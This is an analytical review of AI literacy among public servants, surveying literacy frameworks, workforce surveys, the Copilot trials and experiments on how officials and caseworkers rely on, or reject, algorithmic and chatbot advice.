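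*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a proposal by the European think tank Interface, assigns people to tiers according to what they do with AI. Under this proposal, everyone should know the channels for raising a concern. People whose jobs require AI should also know how to verify its output and when to escalate. Those who operate or oversee high-risk systems, a legal category that includes tools for screening job applicants, should be able to recognise malfunctions, detect bias and decide when to override the system.

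Only the OECD sorts staff by role, so most of the cells below apply a general list to a particular job.

| Framework | Frontline official | Policy analyst | Manager | Buyer of systems | Challenging an output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Magerko | Evaluate AI and use it at work | The same | The same | The same | Evaluation only |
| Annapureddy and colleagues | Know a tool's limits, check its output | The same, and write good prompts | Judge where AI is appropriate, know the law | Know which tool suits which task | Checking one's own output, but not reporting faults |
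| Medaglia and colleagues | Understand data and how models work | Put policy questions in a form AI can answer | Lead AI projects, work across teams | Choose a suitable architecture, assess data quality | Finding faults in data and results |
| OECD | Use tools responsibly, judge independently | The same | Weigh risks, plan governance and training | No separate role | Independent judgement, but not escalation |
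| Interface | Verify outputs, know when to escalate | The same | Depends on the manager's own use of AI | Top tier if the tool is high-risk | Escalation, and override for high-risk systems |

Buyers get the least attention, although their contracts may determine whether a department can later inspect or change a model. The OECD does warn that a government without in-house expertise will know less than its suppliers and may come to depend on them. If a buyer never asked for error rates by type of claimant, the caseworker may be unable to find out whether the score is wrong for shift workers.

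### Two ways to measure literacy

Employers often record only that staff have attended a course, and courses vary widely in length. The OECD describes a one-hour online module at the French health insurance fund and an Austrian certificate that takes eight days of training over three years. Interface would accept a record of attendance for its lowest tier and require a documented assessment of competence only for people who operate or oversee high-risk systems.

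Researchers use self-ratings or performance tests to measure what people have learned. In a self-rating, an official says how much she agrees with a statement such as "I can tell when a chatbot is wrong". In a performance test, she answers questions that have correct answers or looks for planted errors.

In a hypothetical example of how the two can differ, a trainer gives a caseworker 20 recommendations, half of them wrong, before a course and another 20 after it.

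| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations she flags | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Right recommendations she flags | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Difference between the two rates | 30 points | 30 points |

She caught more errors after the course and will probably rate herself more highly. But she also flagged more correct recommendations, and the gap between the two rates has not changed, so she has become more suspicious but no better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones. In an office where 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, her flags would rise from 130 to 430, and the share that are valid would fall from 31% to 16%.

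A self-rating can't show how many algorithmic errors a civil servant misses, because it records only what she believes about herself. She can remember only the errors she caught. If she accepted a wrong score and never heard about the claimant again, she would count that case as a success or forget it. The people who miss the most errors may therefore have the least reason to doubt their ability.

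Self-ratings can also fall when people learn. An analyst who has used a chatbot for a month might rate himself four out of five at judging its output. After a good course shows him how convincing an invented reference can be, he might give himself three. The lower score makes the training look like a failure, but he gave it because he now has a higher standard for a five. Someone else might rate himself highly because he writes good prompts, which is a different skill from noticing what is missing from an answer.

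Tests have weaknesses too. A multiple-choice question about neural networks may measure little more than vocabulary. Even in a test with planted errors, people know there are errors to find, whereas at work they get no warning and may be busy. The most realistic test would slip a few known errors into ordinary work, with safeguards to stop them from reaching a real claimant.

Testers can also ask the official how sure she is of each answer. Her confidence is well calibrated if, for example, she is right about 80% of the time when she says she is 80% sure. A reviewer with time to check only half of her flags could then start with the ones she is surest about. A general statement such as "I feel confident using AI" would not help him choose.

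Few existing AI literacy scales suit officials. Interface cites a 2024 review by Lintner, who found that the validated scales were for students and the general population. Researchers had tested few of them beyond basic validity, and none across cultures. Interface therefore recommends developing a proper measure before anyone issues certificates.

### Surveys of the public workforce

The largest set of responses comes from InnovateUS, a non-profit that trains American public employees. Its October 2026 report covers two years of courses, from June 2024 to May 2026, and draws on 106,300 surveys that participants completed before a course and 67,002 that they completed afterwards. Blake (2026) reports in *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* that 51% of respondents had never used generative AI before their first course. Another 14% had tried it privately but never at work.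 These two groups are the "nearly two-thirds" without workplace experience that McCue (2026) mentions in *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials’ AI Use*.

Among the non-users, 28% said that AI did not apply to their role, 23% did not know how to use it, and 19% were unsure whether they were allowed to. If the non-users are the 51% who had never tried it, that 19% is about one in ten of all respondents. Only their employer can clear up this doubt. It could also discourage officials from reporting a chatbot's mistakes, because they would have to admit they were using it.

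These respondents chose to take a course, so they don't represent the whole workforce. The 51% would be too high if beginners were the most likely to enrol, and too low if enthusiasts were. Gallup's workforce surveys offer a rough comparison. Makridis reports in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* that 43% of US public employees used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024. The InnovateUS figures imply that 35% of respondents had used generative AI at work. That falls between Gallup's two figures, as might be expected of an average over a period of fast growth, but Gallup asked about current use of AI in general.

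Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reports Gallup's finding that 37% of public employees say their organisation has a clear AI strategy. Blake presents the same figure as the share of public organisations that have one. These are different measures, because a department can have a strategy that its caseworkers have never seen, and a rule they don't know about is little help to them in raising an objection.

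After the courses, participants, especially beginners, reported that they could better imagine practical uses for AI. InnovateUS acknowledges that it measured confidence and intentions, not what people later did. It also received far fewer responses after the courses than before, which can create an apparent gain in confidence. Suppose 100 people start a course. At the start, the 63 who will finish rate their confidence at an average of 3.4 out of 5, and the 37 who will drop out rate theirs at 2.6, so the overall average is 3.1. If nobody's confidence changes, the average at the end is 3.4, because only the more confident group is left to answer. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing each person's answers from before and after the course.

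International surveys also combine measures of training and confidence. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) presents an index based on a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the work. Public First, the research firm that ran the survey, bases the index's "education" score on both access to training and people's confidence in their own ability. A country's education score could therefore rise because its officials felt more confident, even if they were no better at finding errors.

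Britain's Government Digital Service studied what officials understood about AI through two surveys and several rounds of interviews, held over six months between 2023 and 2024 with more than 150 participants from over 20 departments (*GDS's user research on AI in government*, 2025). Awareness grew between the two surveys, and respondents had a good understanding of risks such as bias and breaches of privacy. But some had come to think of AI mainly as chatbots. Such an official might not recognise a risk score as AI, so a course on chatbots would leave her no better prepared to question one.

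The researchers found that partial understanding could lead people to think AI suited almost any task, or to worry so much that they blocked its use. They also heard from several people whose interest in AI began with a single presentation, conversation or case study. This is encouraging for those promoting AI, but interest that forms so easily may not rest on much knowledge. The published account gives no percentages, so it shows which misunderstandings exist in government but not how common they are.

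### What the Copilot trials measured

In a trial from 30 September to 31 December 2024, the British government gave 20,000 employees in 12 organisations a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which builds a language model into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, based on 7,115 survey replies. Users picked a range for their daily saving, and the analysts used the midpoint of each range, counting anything over an hour as 60 minutes.

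Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot. But for most of the trial, usage data showed that about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days, so the survey probably under-represented people who had given up on it. Professions and departments with less confidence in AI also reported smaller savings. Confidence may have helped people use the tool well, or enthusiasts may have given generous answers to both questions.

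The survey covered time, satisfaction and effectiveness, and participants raised worries about accuracy mainly in comments and focus groups. Policy staff found that Copilot handled nuance and sources with conflicting opinions poorly. Participants who tried Copilot's agents on a folder of documents also found that the agents had trouble identifying exactly which documents they had used. This is a serious problem for analysts, who can't easily check a claim without knowing where it came from.

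One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, evaluated its 1,000 Copilot licences more thoroughly in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Its analysts collected 300 diaries in which staff recorded each use of Copilot over a week. They also watched staff with and without Copilot do short tasks, and a second analyst scored the results for accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

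| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Time with Copilot (min:sec) | Time without (min:sec) | Average saving in the diaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25:01 | 20:33 | 0.6 hours |
| PowerPoint slides | 1.5 | 5 | 10:47 | 18:30 | None |
| Summarising reports | 4 | 2.5 | 12:37 | 41:34 | 0.8 hours (summarising research) |
| Writing emails | 4.3 | 4 | 7:30 | 7:43 | 0.2 hours |

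Copilot helped with summaries and emails in both the diaries and the observed tasks, but the results for data analysis conflicted. Diary keepers estimated that Copilot saved them more than half an hour each time they used it for data analysis, and they were satisfied with it in at least 74% of these uses. The observed Copilot users, however, were slower and less accurate than colleagues without it. There were only 11 observed sessions, so each average comes from a handful of people whose skills may have differed, and the evaluators treat these results as supplementary. Even so, the observed tasks are the only part of either evaluation in which someone other than the user scored the work, and they show that a satisfied user may not have done the work well.

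Users were also asked in the diary, "have you encountered any false or misleading information presented as fact?" Of these users, 43% said no, 22% said yes, 11% were unsure and 22% left the question blank. A user who never checked Copilot's summaries would answer no, as would one who checked them all against their sources and found no errors. The 43% therefore can't be read as evidence that Copilot was accurate, or the 22% who said yes as an error rate. Interviewees who used Copilot for little more than polishing their own emails tended to report few errors, presumably because a model has less opportunity to invent anything in such work.

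Interpreting the answers requires knowing how much people checked, and the diaries show that this varied by task. For about half of the emails, users spent less time checking than they would have without Copilot. For 15% of the data analyses, they either did no checking or said the comparison made no sense. Data analysis was one of the two tasks on which Copilot users did worst under observation.

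Interviews with the same department's staff suggest that knowledge of the rules was just as uneven. Some Copilot users had not read the security guidance, while others were so unsure of it that they avoided the tool more than they needed to. Many colleagues without licences could not recall any guidance. Users were also less likely to use Copilot if their managers or colleagues seemed hesitant about it, so low use in a team may reflect the manager's views more than what the staff know.

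### Training without a comparison group

The department's analysts also found that staff who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were more satisfied with it, while attendance at the department's own sessions made no consistent difference. But the OECD cites evidence that courses with a trainer work better than self-paced ones. Both could be true, because people can be satisfied with a tool without having learned to use it well. People who already liked Copilot may also have been more willing to spend hours exploring it.

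Programmes that report benefits often can't show how much of the benefit came from the training. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, which announced the InnovateUS report, describes 175 Pennsylvania state employees who were trained to use ChatGPT responsibly and reported saving an average of 95 minutes on the days they used it. Without a similar group that had ChatGPT but no training, nobody can tell how much of the saving came from the course rather than the tool.

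The announcement also gives the example of a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who had received no such training and used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. The worker pasted in confidential details about the family and did not notice that the draft understated signs of danger. Training might well have prevented the breach of confidentiality, since the rule against sharing such details is easy to teach. It is less clear that training would have helped the worker notice the understatement, which required carefully comparing the draft with the facts of the case.

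*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, the Brazilian study mentioned earlier, goes beyond self-report by using official records of how long cases took. Its author, Vinicius Santana Gomes, designed a 20-hour course on how AI works, prompts, platforms, risks and uses in public service. In the health department's internal control office, the average processing time fell by 18.2%, from 17.9 days in 2023 to about 14.7 in 2024. In a second unit, in the economic development department, it fell by 50% during 2025, and output of technical reports rose by 85%.

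Gomes concludes that lack of training was the main barrier in both units. The evidence is too weak to support this, because staff and units were not randomly assigned to the course and there is no comparison with similar offices that didn't take it. Other things changed at the same time. An October 2023 decree set up the advisory office that handled the health department's cases, and Gomes took charge of it. The baseline year was also unusual, because in August 2023 another section sent over a batch of delayed cases close to their legal deadline, and staff had to work on days off to clear them. Processing times might have improved in 2024 simply because there was no such emergency.

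Gomes states that he taught the course, managed both units and signed the report that supplied the main figures for the first unit. He argues that the results are more credible because the course was open to staff from across the government and existed independently of his unit. This makes the course easier for others to repeat, but it doesn't show what would have happened in the unit without the course. He could have learned more by training half the teams first and comparing them with the rest before training everyone.

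Even that comparison would have shown only whether the course made the work faster. An office can process cases faster by writing better drafts or by reading drafts less carefully, and its records would look the same either way. Researchers can tell which happened only by checking a sample of finished cases for errors, or by planting known errors and counting how many of them staff find, as is possible in randomised tests of literacy teaching.

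## Experiments on how officials and caseworkers respond to AI advice

In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance which advice will be wrong. They can also give hundreds of people the same case, change one thing about the advice for a random half, and measure the effect. Since 2020 they have run such experiments with citizens, civil servants, police officers and caseworkers, mostly using invented cases with no real job or benefit at stake.

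### A score that contradicts the file

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three Dutch experiments inspired by the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher with a good record and reputation who lost her job because of an algorithm's score. Each participant acted as a board member of an imaginary secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two.

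For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. One evaluation was positive, one mixed and one negative, and the scores were 8, 6 and 4. The teacher who scored 4 never had the negative evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to believe. A random half of participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate.

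In the first study, 11.5% of participants who saw an algorithm's scores dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, compared with 11.9% of those who saw the consultants' scores. About four in five in each group instead dismissed the teacher with the negative evaluation. The first two studies used members of the public, who can sit on Dutch school boards as parents or other volunteers. The third used civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies.

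| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the human experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The design tests whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert who gives the same number, and these participants did not. It can't show how much the scores influenced them, because nobody made the decision without a score. If people defer too readily to any number, whoever produced it, the results for the algorithm and the expert will look alike, and a caseworker with that habit will still suspend payments she should not. The results also don't rule out a modest preference for the algorithm. With both citizen studies combined, the rates were 11.1% and 10.5%, but the margin of error includes a rate of nearly 15% for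 the algorithm.

It is also unclear whether the people who overrode the score were right. They had read that it was 95% accurate, while the personnel officer's paragraph had no accuracy figure, so anyone who took the claim literally had a good reason to follow the score. The high rate of overrides could reflect sound judgment, underreliance or disbelief in the 95% figure. Because the teachers were fictional, there is no correct answer to check the decisions against.

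Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the civil servants' greater reluctance to follow the algorithm to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had brought down the government a few weeks before the survey. A third of the respondents mentioned it as an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Among the 498 respondents who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and could be due to chance. This supports the explanation, although people who follow such news may differ from their colleagues in other ways. If the explanation is right, the scandal made officials warier of algorithms in general, including one they had no specific reason to doubt.

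Earlier experiments in aviation and healthcare found strong automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest this is because the people in those studies were used to reliable automation, whereas their own participants used an unfamiliar algorithm only once. They expect deference to grow as officials gain experience with systems that usually work. None of the three studies could test this, because each participant made a single decision.

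Whether a study finds automation bias also depends on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four that found no bias, experts did tasks that resembled their own work. Caseworkers have expert knowledge, but on a busy day they may also be rushed, like the online workers.

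In the Dutch task, overriding the score took no more effort than following it, but at work it often does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI system when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. An agency that requires staff to fill in a form to override advice, but not to follow it, is likely to get fewer overrides for the same reason.

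*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public, and found that the public switched their answers more often in every condition. The paper suggests that the cadets' training may have made them better judges of when to rely on AI, but it did not test the cause. The difference is also hard to interpret because switching less often is an advantage only when the first answer was better.

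### Advice that fits what people already believe

People may also follow advice selectively. In their March 2020 study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave the teacher with the lowest score a typical Dutch surname for some participants and the name El Amrani, common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, for others. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% dismissed the low-scoring teacher when she had a Dutch name and 12.3% when she had a Moroccan one. Participants seem to have given the same low score more weight when it matched a negative stereotype.

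This is the best-known evidence of selective adherence in public decisions, but it is fairly weak. If names made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the predicted direction about 4% of the time, and in either direction about 8% of the time. Most of the gap also came from participants who thought human experts had produced the scores.

| Source of the score | Dismissed low-scoring teacher with a Dutch name | Dismissed low-scoring teacher with a Moroccan name |
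|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected an algorithm to make selective adherence worse by giving people a neutral-looking excuse for acting on a prejudice. They found no sign of this. Because the two gaps do not differ significantly, they conclude that people follow both algorithmic and human advice selectively. But they acknowledge that their samples were too small to compare the gaps well, and a difference of one percentage point among 405 people is little evidence about algorithms on its own. They also cite 2019 experiments by Green and Chen that support their conclusion, in which members of the public gave a risk score more weight when it was high for a black defendant or low for a white one.

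Among the civil servants, the pattern reversed. They dismissed the low-scoring teacher 8.3% of the time when she had a Dutch name and 5.0% when she had a Moroccan one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt that professional training explains this, because other research has documented discrimination by trained officials. Respondents may have wanted to look unprejudiced, especially since the invitation came from a panel with links to the government. The researchers think it more likely that the scandal, in which the authorities had singled out families of foreign descent, had made officials alert to discrimination. The survey can't separate these explanations or show how long such alertness lasts.

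An experienced official's existing beliefs may be knowledge rather than prejudice. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, examined this with 124 Dutch police officers in spring 2021. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each crime chose one of two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two places.

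The researchers knew from earlier interviews which place officers would tend to choose. For example, cash machine robbers usually escape by motorway in fast cars, so officers would want to wait near the motorway. The system randomly recommended either the place officers were expected to choose or the other one, and some officers also saw a short explanation. All the officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

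| Recommendation | Average trust without an explanation | Average trust with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched officers' usual judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted a recommendation significantly more when it matched their professional judgment. The explanations had no significant effect. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, although this is only a correlation.

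Selten and colleagues found that police officers trusted recommendations more when they confirmed what the officers already thought. Trust in contrary recommendations was still above the midpoint of the scale, so the researchers overstate the result when they conclude that officers trust only the confirming ones. They call the pattern confirmation bias, but it could be sound reasoning. Suppose an officer and the system each pick the right one of two places 70% of the time, independently of each other. When they agree, they are right 84% of the time (0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09)), but when they disagree, the system is right only half the time. The officer should therefore trust it more when it agrees with her. Her preference is a bias only if she gives her own judgment more weight than her record justifies, and the experiment could not test this because its tasks had no correct answers.

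The result for explanations is also narrower than it looks. For the robbery, the explanation was that suspects often flee by motorway, which experienced officers already know. A note that the system had data on very few stabbings, the kind of "defeater" that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend, might have had a different effect.

The Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment in which some of the AI advice was discriminatory (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants were not civil servants, but government officials often choose between applicants too.

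Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well. Some decided alone. Others got advice from a "generic" AI system that favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" one that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

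Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the system graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Yet the advice still changed who they chose. Participants without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system, and with the discriminatory system participants discriminated against women and Italians. A manager who saw how often these professionals departed from the advice might have thought that human oversight was working well.

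Participants' own preferences also mattered. For instance, those who said they preferred German applicants chose more of them. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as participants overriding the fair system to suit their preferences, and following the generic one more when it agreed with them. But they also found that preferences had about the same effect whether participants used the fair system, the generic one or neither. The effects of prejudice and advice therefore seem to have added together, which isn't selective adherence. The distinction matters to an agency deciding whether to remove bias from a system. If the effects add together, a fairer system will improve even a prejudiced official's decisions, but officials who adhere selectively can ignore fair advice whenever it doesn't suit them.

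### Right answers that caseworkers did not use

In a more recent experiment, every question had a correct answer, which makes it possible to distinguish overreliance from underreliance. The experiment concerned the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), a US government programme that helps low-income households buy food. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. The caseworkers help people apply for SNAP and many other programmes but don't decide claims.

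Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions on topics where auditors often find mistakes. One question was whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status. A control group of 31 answered unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers had generated right and wrong suggestions in advance with language models, and experts had checked them, so the researchers could set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels from 53% to 100%.

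The control group got 49% of the answers right, roughly twice what guessing would achieve. Caseworkers did better on average even with the weakest chatbots (53–73% accurate), getting 57.1% right. Those with chatbots that were 80–93% accurate got 73.2%, and those with the best (96–100%) got 76.3%.

The averages hide a lot of harm on easy questions. For 35 of the questions, the researchers had both a right suggestion and a plausible wrong one, so they could compare the effects. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the share of suggestions that would have to be right for caseworkers to do as well with the chatbot as without it.

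| Difficulty | Correct with no suggestion | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

On easy questions, a right suggestion added 10 points and a wrong one took away 45, so a chatbot that was right three times out of four would have made caseworkers less accurate. On hard questions, wrong suggestions did little harm, and even a chatbot that was usually wrong would have helped. An agency that tests only a chatbot's overall accuracy could miss that it makes staff worse at work they already do well. The 81% figure is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy and the researchers deliberately picked the most plausible wrong suggestions.

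With the most accurate chatbots, caseworkers made the opposite mistake and rejected correct advice. Their accuracy kept pace with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, and then fell behind. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers whose chatbot was right every time still got only 65% of the hard questions right. Because the chatbot's answers were all correct, they must have rejected about a third of its answers to those questions, most of which they could not have answered alone. Gosciak and colleagues consider rejecting correct answers a much larger problem than overreliance if chatbots keep improving. A real chatbot that Nava, a public benefit corporation, built for these caseworkers scored between 76% and 82% on the same sets of questions, close to where the plateau begins.

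The caseworkers could not tell how good their chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement with the chatbot did not differ significantly between good and bad ones. Years of experience made little difference to their scores. Caseworkers given a bad chatbot behaved much like those given a good one, so the first group relied on it too much and the second too little. Telling everyone to be more sceptical might have helped the first group but hurt the second.

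The caseworkers also had no way to check the suggestions, because the researchers had asked them not to use Google or other outside tools. The experiment therefore measures how well caseworkers can judge a suggestion from memory, whereas in an office they could open the policy manual if they had time. Of the caseworkers, 37% failed a question testing whether they were reading carefully, although their results did not differ significantly from the others'.

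Gosciak and colleagues suggest that chatbots quote the relevant policy word for word, so that a caseworker can verify an answer without searching for the policy. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an assistant of this kind for the Superior Court of Los Angeles. When someone is sued over a debt and does not respond, the court can rule for the creditor by default, but its staff must first check that the paperwork meets more than a dozen legal requirements. They have about four minutes per case. The researchers found that, of 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment, 4% had defects serious enough to have prevented it.

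The assistant makes a recommendation on each requirement and highlights the passages in the court file that support it. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. On requirements that took a lot of searching, it reduced errors by up to 62%. The SNAP chatbots, by contrast, did not save caseworkers meaningful time. The student study compared the whole assistant with no assistant, so it doesn't show how much the highlighted passages contributed. The students also had more time than court staff do, and a reviewer with four minutes might not click on the passages.

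### Documents, data and policy advice

We know much less from experiments about work like the analyst's. *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few with public servants, a test of 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. Some answered questions about an insurer's long report on its finances and risks, and others used a large insurance dataset to answer questions. For each task, the researchers randomly gave some staff an application built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

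| Task and measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents: quality, out of 4 | 2.21 | 1.89 |
| Documents: time | 33 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Data: quality, out of 40 | 32.3 | 36.5 |
| Data: time | 33.5 minutes | 32.5 minutes |

When staff used AI, their document answers were 17% higher in quality and they finished 34% faster, but their data answers were 12% lower in quality and took about as long. The Department for Business and Trade found a similar pattern when it observed staff using Copilot, which helped them summarise reports but made their data analysis slower and less accurate. The two studies involved different tools and different staff, so their agreement makes the pattern more believable, at least for the models of that period.

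Both Irish results need some discounting. Staff chose their own task, so the data group included many technical specialists, who did very well without AI. The group's spreadsheet also had ready-made summary tables. In the documents task, a quarter or more of those without AI answered two of the questions with little more than "yes" or "no", which earned them 0 or 1 out of 4. Fewer than 5% of those with AI did so, because the application tended to write longer answers. Part of the 17% may therefore reflect length rather than understanding. Participants also timed themselves, and about a quarter of those who signed up for each task dropped out.

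The results for individual questions may be more useful to a ministry today than the averages. Staff with AI did well when the answer was in one section of the report, and worse when they had to gather information from all of it. An answer that covers half of the relevant passages looks complete to someone who has not read the rest. Fitzpatrick and colleagues did not count how many wrong answers the application gave or how many of those the staff corrected. In a later survey with only 51 responses, a third of the AI users who replied said they had submitted the application's answers unchanged, and half said they had combined them with their own knowledge.

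The weaker readers appeared to benefit most. Staff who scored in the bottom half on a first test without AI improved from 1.38 to 2.12 when they used it. Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, since people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next. Fitzpatrick and colleagues did not examine whether these staff could spot the application's mistakes, though weaker readers may well struggle with this most.

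Participants were also given the questions, so they didn't have to consider whether these were the right ones, as the analyst must when a brief assumes that pensioners don't claim a benefit because they haven't heard of it. In *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, Leigh and Wong (2024) planned a trial with tasks closer to the analyst's. Australian public servants would complete four fictional tasks, two with AI and two without, and senior colleagues would grade their advice. The registration lists no results, and with 10 to 20 participants the trial could have detected only a large effect.

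### What the employer wants

Participants in all of these experiments could disagree with the advice, but none could report a faulty system to someone able to fix it. The studies therefore measure overrides and corrections, and provide no direct evidence on contestation or escalation. They also mostly leave out what the employer wants, which came up when the Joint Research Centre interviewed some of its participants afterwards.

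The 13 professionals who took part in these interviews and workshops thought their job was to represent their employer's point of view, and they expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the system's had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's own summary, recommends giving people such guidance, along with data on their performance and possible biases. These volunteers from private companies can't represent civil servants, but their answers suggest why a professional might follow advice that she recognises as discriminatory.

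Choi, Jo and Schnell (2026), in *Value alignment in the public sector*, designed an experiment to test the employer's influence directly. They planned to recruit 1,800 people for an online survey between 21 May and 22 June 2026 and randomly assign each to a scenario with a bureaucratic, innovative or participatory management style. Each scenario also presents the AI system as serving one of four sets of values. One of their questions is whether frontline officials rely more on a system whose values match their manager's.

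The trial's registration, last updated on 3 June 2026, contains no results. The trial's main outcomes are how officials behave, how they perceive AI and how willing they are to use it. Willingness is hard to interpret without knowing whether the advice was right, because a management style that leads officials to use more good advice may also lead them to accept more bad advice.

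## Experiments on whether AI literacy helps people reject wrong advice

The caseworkers in the food-assistance experiment could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether teaching people about AI solves this problem.

Some researchers compare people who already know a lot about AI with people who know little. These comparisons can't show what a course would do, because the two groups may also differ in education, mathematical ability and job. To find out, researchers have to teach one group, leave a similar group untaught and give both the same advice.

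### People who already know more about AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After answering, most participants saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Whether the recommendation was right or wrong was random. The researchers also scored each person's "AI background" by combining their results on two quiz questions with their familiarity with AI and their experience of using it or writing code.

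People with no AI background switched their answers after 20% of the algorithm's recommendations. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident and more knowledge corrects it.

The analysis combines switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones, so the fall in switching from 25% to 16% isn't a direct measure of automation bias. Knowledgeable people could have resisted bad advice, ignored good advice, or both. The size of the fall is also doubtful. The published coefficients give 16% only for a perfect background score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.86, where the curve gives about 19%. The raw switching rates do decline among people with above-average scores, so some of the fall is probably real.

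The rise at the lower end is based on more respondents, and it should worry governments that rely on one-hour modules. If teaching had the same effect as existing knowledge, which this survey can't show, a short course might move officials from mild distrust to the part of the curve where trust is highest.

*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?* (Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, 2025) distinguished good advice from bad in an online programming experiment. The sample was 542 American programmers, according to a summary of the same title by OwnYourAI, a vendor. According to the researchers' plan, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, the bad advice arises when a coding assistant that has not seen a data file guesses its column names and suggests code that refers to columns that don't exist.

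Programmers with higher AI literacy took less advice, both good and bad, though the reduction was greater for bad advice. OwnYourAI, reporting the result second-hand, puts the overall reduction at 3.5% for each standard deviation of literacy, which would be small. The researchers had expected literate programmers to take relatively more of the good advice in the next task, because they would blame the missing file rather than the model. Instead, these programmers' mistrust extended beyond the bad advice.

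The plan also suggests why earlier studies conflict. In a 2023 experiment by Pinski and colleagues, people who had read about AI delegated more decisions to it, by 14.1 percentage points. The AI improved people's results on average, so trusting it was sensible. A lesson that increases trust looks like a success when most of the advice is right, but would look like a failure if most of it were wrong.

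### Knowing about AI and judging oneself

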